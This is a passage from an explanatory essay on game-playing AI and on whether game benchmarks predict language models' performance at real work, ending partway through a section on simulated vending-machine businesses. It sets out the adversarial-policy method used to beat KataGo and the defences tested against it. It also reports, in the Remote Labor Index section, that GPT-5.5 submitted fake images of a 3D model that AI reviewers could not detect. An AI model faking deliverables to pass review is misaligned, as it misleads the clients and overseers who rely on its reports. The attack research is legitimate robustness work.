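The search decides which move to explore next by giving each one a score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result when the search tried this move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of explorations from this position, n is the number that began with this move, and c is a setting that controls how strongly the search favors less-explored moves. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1.5. Move A has an average of 0.5, a probability of 0.4 and 79 explorations, so it scores 0.575. Move B has a lower average of 0.3 and a lower probability of 0.2, but only 9 explorations, so it scores 0.6 and the search tries it next. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move it explored most.

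After each game, training reduces two errors. The first is (z − v)², where v is the result the network predicted and z is the actual result. If the network predicted 0.6, this error is 2.56 after a loss (z = −1) and 0.16 after a win (z = 1). The second is the gap between the network's move probabilities and the share of exploration the search gave each move. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so the network learns from a slightly stronger player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes KataGo, a Go program that learns in the same way, as using each step to improve on the last.

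The network lets the search examine far fewer positions. In its 2018 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

MuZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2020, could search without being given the rules. One network turns the position into an internal summary, another predicts how a move will change that summary and what reward will follow, and a third estimates the best move and the likely result. The summary only has to be good enough to predict rewards, results and moves, so it need not describe the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, did slightly better in Go, and set records on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

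MuZero planned without being given the rules, which removed one of several properties that make a game closed. It still learned from games run on an exact simulator that could be restarted at any time and scored them perfectly. For each Atari game, it used 20 billion frames, more than ten years of play at normal speed.

### What replaced the rules and the score

These programs could only play their games. People also used the method on other problems, but each time they first had to supply substitutes for the rules and the score.

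| Project | In place of the rules | In place of the score | What remained of AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Arithmetic | One point lost per multiplication used | Nearly all of it, without an opponent |
| Video compression with MuZero (2022) | The compression software | Whether the program beat its own past results | Nearly all of it |
| AlphaProof (2024) | The proof checker Lean | Whether Lean accepts the proof | Network, search and training, plus human proofs |
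| Plasma control (2022) | A physics simulator | A weighted mix of targets | Reinforcement learning with a network |

AlphaTensor looked for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers, meaning methods that use fewer multiplications. DeepMind turned the search into a puzzle that starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers encoding the problem. Each move subtracts a simple block that stands for one multiplication, and when only zeros remain, the moves form a correct method. There could be more than a trillion possible moves, too many to list, so the network generated a sample. The developers could make as many solved puzzles as they liked by adding simple blocks together.

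Strassen's method needs 49 multiplications to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers. AlphaTensor found a way to do it with 47, though only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With ordinary numbers, it cut the count for multiplying a 4-by-5 grid by a 5-by-5 one from 80 to 76. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had removed one multiplication from another of its methods, so its results were very good but not all optimal.

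In the video project, MuZero chose how much detail to keep in each frame, within a file size limit. Quality and size are hard to combine into one number, so the developers rewarded the program for beating its usual past performance on the same video, which made each result something like a win or a loss. DeepMind reported files about 4% smaller on average for the same quality.

AlphaProof is the mathematics program most closely related to AlphaZero. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems by hand into the formal language Lean. AlphaProof then took up to three days on some of them, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

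The plasma project is the most interesting one for moving beyond closed worlds, because its network controlled a physical machine. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion reactor that uses magnets to keep a very hot gas, called plasma, from touching its walls. Working with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, DeepMind trained a network to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils from 92 measurements, 10,000 times a second. The network was trained entirely in simulation, then controlled the real reactor without further training. It held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once.

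The simulator was only roughly right, so the developers randomly varied the uncertain quantities during training. They also penalised the program for steering into conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. This works when experts know where their model is wrong, as plasma physicists largely did. The real experiments also lasted only a couple of seconds, so a bad controller's failure would have been obvious quickly. The project used no tree search or self-play, so it is evidence for reinforcement learning in simulators but hardly any for AlphaZero's particular method.

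DeepMind chose which problems to attempt and which results to announce, and nobody has published a list of its failed attempts. These successes show that the method can work with a good substitute for the rulebook, but not how often somebody will manage to build one.

### How much AlphaFold owes to AlphaGo

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks, uses a different technique from DeepMind's game-playing programs, though people often credit its success to them. DeepMind did form the AlphaFold team after the match with Lee Sedol. AlphaFold's creators Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

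AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured, much as a program learns to label photographs from correctly labeled examples. It also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, because parts that touch tend to change together. It makes no moves, searches no tree, has no opponent and earns no reward for winning. Its designers also built in a good deal of chemistry and geometry, a kind of human knowledge that AlphaZero did not use.

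AlphaGo and AlphaFold came from the same laboratory, used neural networks and plenty of computing power, and tackled similar kinds of problems. Hassabis has said that he looks for a vast number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either a lot of data or an accurate simulator. Protein folding had all of these. Biologists had also run a blind contest every two years since 1994, in which teams predicted protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of everyone else. AlphaGo therefore gave the AlphaFold project confidence and a sense of which problems were suitable, neither of which is a skill that a program learned from Go.

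### Watson after Jeopardy!

After Deep Blue, IBM built Watson to play Jeopardy!, an American quiz show in which contestants race to respond to clues full of puns and hints. In February 2011 Watson beat the show's two most successful players, finishing with $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600. It found candidate answers in a large store of text, scored the evidence for each in over a hundred ways, and combined the scores with weights learned from past clues. It buzzed in when its confidence was high enough.

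Jeopardy!'s writers guarantee that every clue has one correct response, and about 95% of the answers are titles of Wikipedia articles. The game still looked much more like the real world than chess, because it has no short list of legal moves and its clues use the whole of English. But IBM's team had tens of thousands of old clues with their answers and could test any change to the program against them overnight.

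IBM soon took Watson into cancer care. It worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to build a product that read a patient's details and ranked treatments. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. The trainers had used small numbers of invented patients, 635 for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, whose treatments Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors had chosen. Another cancer centre, MD Anderson in Houston, spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before using it on patients. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022.

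The obvious explanation is that nobody can look up the right treatment for a particular patient. Good hospitals disagree, and survival takes years to measure and depends partly on luck. IBM used one hospital's preferences as the standard instead. Hospitals elsewhere judged Watson by how often it agreed with their own doctors, which is weak evidence of whether patients lived longer.

The skill that won Jeopardy! was also the wrong one for medicine. A quiz answer that fits many passages is probably right, but in medicine one small new trial can outweigh many older papers. Mark Kris, a lung cancer specialist who helped to train Watson, gave IEEE Spectrum the example of a drug that American regulators had approved on striking results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors changed their practice at once, but a system that goes by the amount of evidence would not have. IBM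 made things worse by selling the product before anyone had shown that it helped.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

A program can also be weaker inside its own game than its record implies. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and its network plays about as well as top professionals even without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues trained another program to beat it, as follows:

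1. They started with a network that knew nothing and had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from the games.
2. They trained the attacker only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When the attacker searched ahead, it asked KataGo's network what KataGo would play. A program in ordinary self-play assumes that its opponent thinks as it does.
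4. They began with old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, which also searched more, whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and a simple rule about passing stopped it, so the researchers added the rule and trained a second attacker. That one got KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo had many chances to save the ring but didn't take them. It typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until just before it lost the ring, often one move before.

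This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on good home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacker plays Go badly enough that ordinary amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those same amateurs. An Elo rating cannot represent this cycle because it places every player on a single scale.

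People can use the attacker's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong player, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anybody. Other people have beaten several other Go programs in the same way, and the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur.

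KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the trap. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but a little more training brought its win rate back up to 47%. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence and two others against new attackers.

| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
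|---|---|---|
| Practice on examples of the trap, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with more examples, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence in turn | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network, trained from scratch | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo needs to examine only about 64 positions per move to be superhuman, so these were very strong opponents. Each defence handled the attacks it had trained against, but lost to a variation that a human would find just as easy to answer. One new attacker didn't use the ring, and instead got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

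The defences helped somewhat. A new attacker won 81% of games against the program with nine rounds of practice, but only 4% when that program searched eight times as deeply. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, some of the newer tricks are also harder for people to copy. One of them, for example, requires more precision the more KataGo searches. Tseng and colleagues still think attackers have the advantage, partly because each attack took a fraction of the compute that the defence did.

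Their favoured explanation is self-play. A program that practises only against itself encounters only the mistakes it can make itself. In Hogarth's terms, its experience leaves out part of the target, and here more self-play did not fill the gap. The result also limits what "superhuman" means in Go. KataGo is better than the best human against opponents who try to play well, and its record came only from games against such opponents.

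The weakness may not have gone away. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that he could now beat the top programs by pretending to be an idiot. He says his moves are so strange that the program follows them until it collapses, even when he gives it nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He spoke of Go programs in general and named AlphaGo, which has not played in public since 2017, so this is a boast about a known weakness, not a test result.

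The attack relied largely on having a frozen copy of the target to practise on, which an attacker outside Go may not have. But it did carry over a little to programs it hadn't trained against, beating Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, though a weak player should never beat either.

### Extra pieces against grandmasters

Grandmasters have also played handicap games like those titotal tried against Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modeled on AlphaZero, and volunteers have built versions of it that start without a piece. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these bots on his home computers, published most of the results below. He has a stake in the results, but the games are public.

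| What Leela gives up | Time for each human player | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Very fast ("bullet") | Hikaru Nakamura | Drawn match |
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela won 9½–4½ |
| Rook | Mostly the same | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players rated 1900 to 2463 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

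Kaufman recalls in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, had expected the rook to make more of a difference. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could finish ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters and nine International Masters failed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, succeeded. He won 20 to 14 after being behind at the end of his first day.

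The Elo formula turns such results into ratings. In the slow games, played at a chess club in Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela scored 22 points from 31, or 71%. Under the formula, a player scores 71% against opponents rated about 155 points lower. Leela's opponents averaged 2166, so Leela, playing without a rook, performed at 2321, roughly the level of a strong club master. The same calculation gives 2909 for its blitz games against top-50 grandmasters.

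Those two figures differ by almost 600 points because the humans had different amounts of time to think. Leela played at blitz speed in both cases. Nakamura lost 14–2 in blitz with an extra knight, but Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a player rated about 2600 would break even with an extra knight in slow games. If so, Carlsen, rated 2804, could expect to score about three points in every four games. The 2600 estimate rests on few slow games at knight odds, only two of them from Jerusalem.

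Leela reached this level partly through knowledge of how people go wrong, which AlphaZero could not have learned by playing itself. An ordinary engine assumes perfect replies, so when it starts a rook down it rates every move as losing and has little reason to prefer a difficult position to a simple one. Leela's developers first added "contempt", a setting that makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that the networks they later trained for particular handicaps were much stronger. The resulting program avoids exchanges, keeps the position complicated and waits.

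The human winners in Jerusalem did the opposite and traded pieces until the extra rook decided the game. They had to play almost perfectly. Every winner had an accuracy score of at least 97% on the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Against Leela, one serious mistake uses up the advantage of an extra rook.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three handicap games against KataGo in Seoul. He received two stones, worth about 17 points, and five hours. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, ran on four graphics cards of a type released in 2020, and could not compute during his turns. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), reported that KataGo's second move of the first game made all of Shin's preparation useless, and he lost. For the second game he chose an opening that settled large areas early, to leave less of the board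 to fight over, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won by 4½ points. 천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, reports that he won the last game by 11½.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but others had been beating it for years with the ring trick and without a head start. Shin, the best player in the world, played good Go and needed a two-stone head start to win. Pelrine gave KataGo a nine-stone head start and still won by playing a kind of Go the program had never had to face. Shin's extra stones helped make up for a gap in skill, but even nine extra stones did not help KataGo recognize the ring.

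Within a game, skill and material can substitute for each other at a rate that changes with the situation. Skill counts for more when the position is complicated and the opponent is short of time. Material counts for more when fewer decisions remain, which is why Shin and the Jerusalem winners both tried to simplify the game. The value of material also varies. Leela Chess Zero evaluates starting without a rook as a handicap of about four pawns, rather than the five beginners learn, because a rook in the corner can't do much until the board opens up. It evaluates starting without a knight at about three pawns, the same as the beginner's value.

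## Do language models that play better also work better?

Language models, unlike KataGo, can attempt both games and paid work, so an employer choosing among them might hope that the one that plays best also works best.

### Scores on most tests rise together

AI researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranked models on more than a dozen benchmarks and measured how well each pair of rankings agreed. It used the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are n models, and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, then

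rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model that does well at mathematics usually does well at coding too.

Chess seems to fit this pattern. One 2026 analysis of Epoch's data grouped 27 benchmarks by how similarly the same models scored on them. Three grouping methods all put chess puzzles, in which the model must find the best move, with software engineering, website building and a test of economically useful tasks. The analyst guessed that all of these require thinking several steps ahead. But the same methods also grouped GeoGuessr, a game of working out where a photograph was taken, with science questions and school mathematics competitions, which is harder to explain. For many pairs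 of benchmarks, only a few models had taken both, so some of the groupings may be accidental.

### Newer models are better at nearly everything

Epoch warns that release dates inflate its correlations. A model from 2019 will rank below a model from 2025 on almost any test, so any two tests that include models from both years will appear to agree. To see how this can mislead, suppose a firm has tested nine models, three from each of three years, on chess puzzles and on running a simulated shop.

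| Year | Model | Chess puzzles solved | Shop profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A | 10% | $300 |
| 2024 | B | 15% | $200 |
| 2024 | C | 20% | $100 |
| 2025 | D | 40% | $600 |
| 2025 | E | 45% | $500 |
| 2025 | F | 50% | $400 |
| 2026 | G | 70% | $900 |
| 2026 | H | 75% | $800 |
| 2026 | I | 80% | $700 |

Six of the nine models are two places apart in the two rankings and the other three are in the same place, so the sum of d² is 24. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 24)/(9 × 80), or 0.8, which is higher than Epoch's median. But within each year, the better a model plays chess, the worse it runs a shop. A firm that used chess to choose among G, H and I in 2026 would pick the least profitable of the three.

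Real data show some of this effect. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release date and correlated their scores on four older benchmarks within each period. The average correlation was 0.90 for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 for those from the following six months, and 0.43 for those from late 2024 onwards. Krakauer links the fall to models trained to reason at length, which improved more at hard mathematics than at recalling facts. The drop is at best suggestive, because the last period has only four models, and by then the best models were close to full marks on some of the tests, which leaves little difference to measure.

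### One ability or many?

If a single underlying ability explained every score, any sufficiently difficult test would rank models in the same order. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried out this assumption on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicted each score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

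where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the Elo formula in another form, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and if a is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula explained about 71% of the variation in scores on average.

If one number summarises a model's general capability, a chess score is useful to an employer only because it helps to estimate that number, and a mathematics test would do just as well. Game scores would be especially useful only if they helped to predict performance at work beyond what general capability predicts.

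Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for what remains in benchmark scores once general capability is removed. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, then the weighted sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first sum, taken as general capability, accounted for about half of the variation. It gave BALROG, a set of games, roughly the same weight as science questions and coding, so games measured general capability about as well as the other tests did.

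The second sum gave high scores to models that were good at simulated office work, at operating a desktop computer and at Factorio, a video game about building factories. It gave low scores to models that were good at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, which explains the title. The pattern was barely stronger than random data would produce, so it is only a hint that performance in a long game with many actions may give extra information about performance in office work, which also takes many actions.

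Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores rise together. One deep ability may improve everything at once, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. The two explanations look almost the same in the data, but the difference matters to an employer. If the second is right, game scores forecast work only as long as developers keep improving both, and a company that trained its model heavily on one kind of game could raise the model's scores on that game without making it better at work. Epoch sees Claude's particular strengths as slight evidence for the second explanation.

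### Games that nobody has explained

Chess is a poor test of how a model handles something new, because every language model has been trained on a lot of text about it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize, avoids this problem. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for official scores private. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to judge a machine's generality by how much it can learn, and ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to that.

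People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but every frontier model scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how ARC Prize ran it.

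ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups:

- **Standard.** Every model gets the same minimal interface. It can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write, like a chess player who forgets everything between moves except what is on a notepad.
- **Adapted.** The model uses the memory features that its developer built. It keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and software condenses the history when it gets too long.

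OpenAI argues in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the adapted setup is closer to how people really use its models. ARC Prize still prefers a common interface for comparing companies, but now publishes both scores. Both positions are reasonable, because an employer comparing models needs equal conditions, while one forecasting a model's work also wants to know how it does with the memory it would have on the job.

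Astra's score depended more on the setup than on reasoning effort. As ARC Prize varied the effort, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup but never fell below 96.7% in the adapted one. Many of Astra's failures in the standard setup therefore probably came from losing track of what it had learned, and fewer from being unable to work out the rules. Its notes were unusually compact, and recorded objects, positions and planned moves in its own shorthand.

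In the adapted setup, Astra also used fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median person who completed the level. These people came from a group of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not chosen for their skill at puzzles. So Astra learned these games faster than a typical person, but that doesn't make it superhuman at them.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by November, but only in the adapted setup. In the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 does not represent the open-endedness of the real world, since its games involve no chance and have fixed mechanics and goals. Players don't get the rules, but the games are closed in nearly every other way.

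### Projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index tests models on work instead of games. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the website Upwork, worth more than $144,000 in total. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio and data analysis. A typical one took a professional 11.5 hours. The model gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human reviewers compare the model's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version. The score is the share of projects that pass.

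The best score was 2.5% in October 2025. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, against 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to 凤凰网. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50. American export controls also interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but it would still have come first, with 14.6%, if it had failed all 22 remaining projects.

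The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI ones. The AI reviewers ranked the models in roughly the right order, but overstated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model. A chess program can't fake a result like this, because illegal moves are rejected and a checkmate is visible on the board.

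When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported scores on the index of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. These scores can be compared with the ARC-AGI-3 results for the same versions.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 16.1% |
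| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | – |

The dashes mark missing scores. ARC Prize's *Results* has no ARC-AGI-3 figure for Fable 5 or Opus 5.5, and Anthropic published its table about a week before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. The 79% for Fable 5.2 comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

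Only three models have scores on both tests. In the standard setup, they rank in the same order at games as at freelance work. But GPT-5.5 is the oldest of the three and Fable 5.2 the newest, so we would expect the same order even if games and work had nothing in common except that newer models do better at both. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scores two points higher at games than Fable 5.2, which completed about twice as many freelance projects. That gap is weak evidence that Astra plays better, since both models scored close to the maximum.

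The sizes of the gains are more informative than the order. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the standard game score rose about 150-fold, while the share of acceptable freelance projects rose a little more than threefold. Anyone who judged Astra's usefulness at work by its games would have greatly overestimated it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day after the model's release, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, predicted that it would have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. Astra failed about four freelance projects in five. Fable 5.2 then halved the distance to the 60% mark within about two months, so the trouble may not last.

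### Two models from the same month

A fairer comparison needs models released at about the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and both have ARC-AGI-3 scores from the standard setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists results for both models on many other tests.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 30.2% | 7.8% |
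| AutomationBench (professional work) | 26.9% | 18.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 70.2% | 65.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 52.6% | 37.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 73.2% | 83.0% |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering software) | 12.5% | 55.9% |

OpenAI gives scores for both models on 18 tests, not counting other ARC puzzles and the safety tests. Opus 5, much the better game player, led on 11 of them, including every test of coding and computer use. Sol led on the other seven, which cover mathematics, science questions, medicine, engineering design and hacking. If skill at the games were unrelated to the other tests, Opus 5 would be expected to lead on about nine, so 11 is unremarkable. The split by subject is more interesting because it resembles a weak pattern that Epoch found, in which models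 that did better at a long game tended to do better at office work and worse at hard mathematics. However, this comparison covers only two models, and one of the two companies chose the tests.

One model can score far higher than another on a game benchmark and barely higher on a broader set of tests. GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, but it scored 61.2 to Sol's 60.9 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests.

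### When the game doesn't wait

All of these tests let a model think without a time limit before it acts. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) instead uses 100 small video games, built by AI agents, that keep running while the player decides. In one, the player has to type a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving. The researchers could also slow the games down or pause them between moves to see how much of a model's failure came from time pressure alone.

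GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% when they ran four times slower, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused until it acted. It passed 66% on separate versions of the games, rebuilt so that speed didn't matter. More reasoning helped only when the game paused. At full speed, Astra passed 8% with low reasoning effort and 9% with high effort, because the time spent on extra reasoning offset its benefit. One of the researchers played 20 of the games for the first time and passed nine.

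Astra's pass rate at full speed rose to 31% when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write programs, because its scripts found the moving keys and clicked them within a fifth of a second. A capable model can therefore work around part of the problem, provided it can foresee what the script will need to do.

Time pressure can also reverse a ranking. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev, a much faster model that picks from a list of possible actions, on six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. Progress was scored from 0 to 100. Sol did better in five of the six when the games paused for each decision, but when they kept running, Sol averaged 1.5 and Jev 13.5. Sol took about 19 seconds to respond and Jev took half a second, so Mario had often run into the enemy before Sol decided to jump.

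We can learn little from either result about freelance projects, for which the agents had up to 24 hours. The time allowed for each decision matters for work such as handling a live phone call or steering a machine. An employer would need to check that the game and the job allow about the same time per decision before using a game ranking to choose a model.

The two kinds of model can also work together. Pan and colleagues had Sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections with the clock stopped, and write instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.5 to 24.2, and Jev improved in all six kinds of game.

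### Chance and goals without an end

*Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025), a business simulation, differs from closed games in two other ways. The player runs a theme park and takes one action each morning, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic or setting a research plan. Guests then choose where to go partly at random, so the same action can bring in different amounts of money. The player tries to make the park as valuable as possible in 50 days, or 100 on the harder setting, and no position counts as a win.

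Human experts beat the best AI agents by a factor of 11.4 on the easy setting and 15.3 on the harder one, where players have to plan further ahead. The models failed to learn how the park worked even after 100 days of practice in which they could undo actions and test ideas. Yet language models had already overtaken the human result in Vending-Bench, a simpler simulated business.

But the models were from 2025, and the best model released in the next few months still scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The best score has since reached 100%, and the gap in the theme park test may have closed just as fast. The theme park test is also still a closed game in most respects. It is most useful for showing which difficulties come from chance and long planning, without those added by unpredictable people and disputed goals.

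### Teaching language models to play

Researchers have trained models on games and then tested them on other tasks to see whether the training helps, much as others taught chess to schoolchildren.

In the 2025 project SPIRAL, researchers trained a small language model by having it play simple two-player games against copies of itself, including a form of poker with only three cards. The model's scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests rose by 8% to 9% on average, although the training contained no mathematics problems. The researchers thought the games had strengthened habits such as working through cases one by one and calculating the average value of a bet. This fits the shared-elements theory of transfer, since working through cases also helps with mathematics problems.

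*Play to Generalize*, from the same year, describes similar training on arcade games such as Snake for a model that can read images. The model improved on visual mathematics questions and did better than models that other teams trained directly on visual reasoning problems. Those models are only a rough active control, because their developers didn't all train them the same way. A third project, lmgame-Bench, found that training on one game improved a model's play in other games and its results on some planning tasks.

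These gains look better than those of the chess pupils. A plausible reason is that a language model has already read a huge amount of mathematics, and practice at games may teach it to use that knowledge more carefully. If so, the games bring out an existing ability, and the gain should shrink in larger models that have already been trained extensively to reason. The tests also have exact answers, so the training carried over from one checkable task to another. Playing poker against a copy of itself gives a model no practice at working out what a freelance client with a vague brief wants.

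## From simulated shops to real ones

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has had language models run a small retail business in a simulation and has also put them in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café with real money. These tasks are easier to compare than puzzles and freelance work, which have little in common. The best models make thousands of dollars a year in the simulation, but most of the real businesses have lost money.

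### One simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, and moves the goods from a storage unit to the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model needs to keep good notes.

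Andon made this version harder than the first after watching real machines at work. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait and switch, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries come late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and customers write in to demand refunds. The score is the bank balance on the last day, so unsold stock counts for nothing. Andon averages five or six runs per model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these results from September:

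| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

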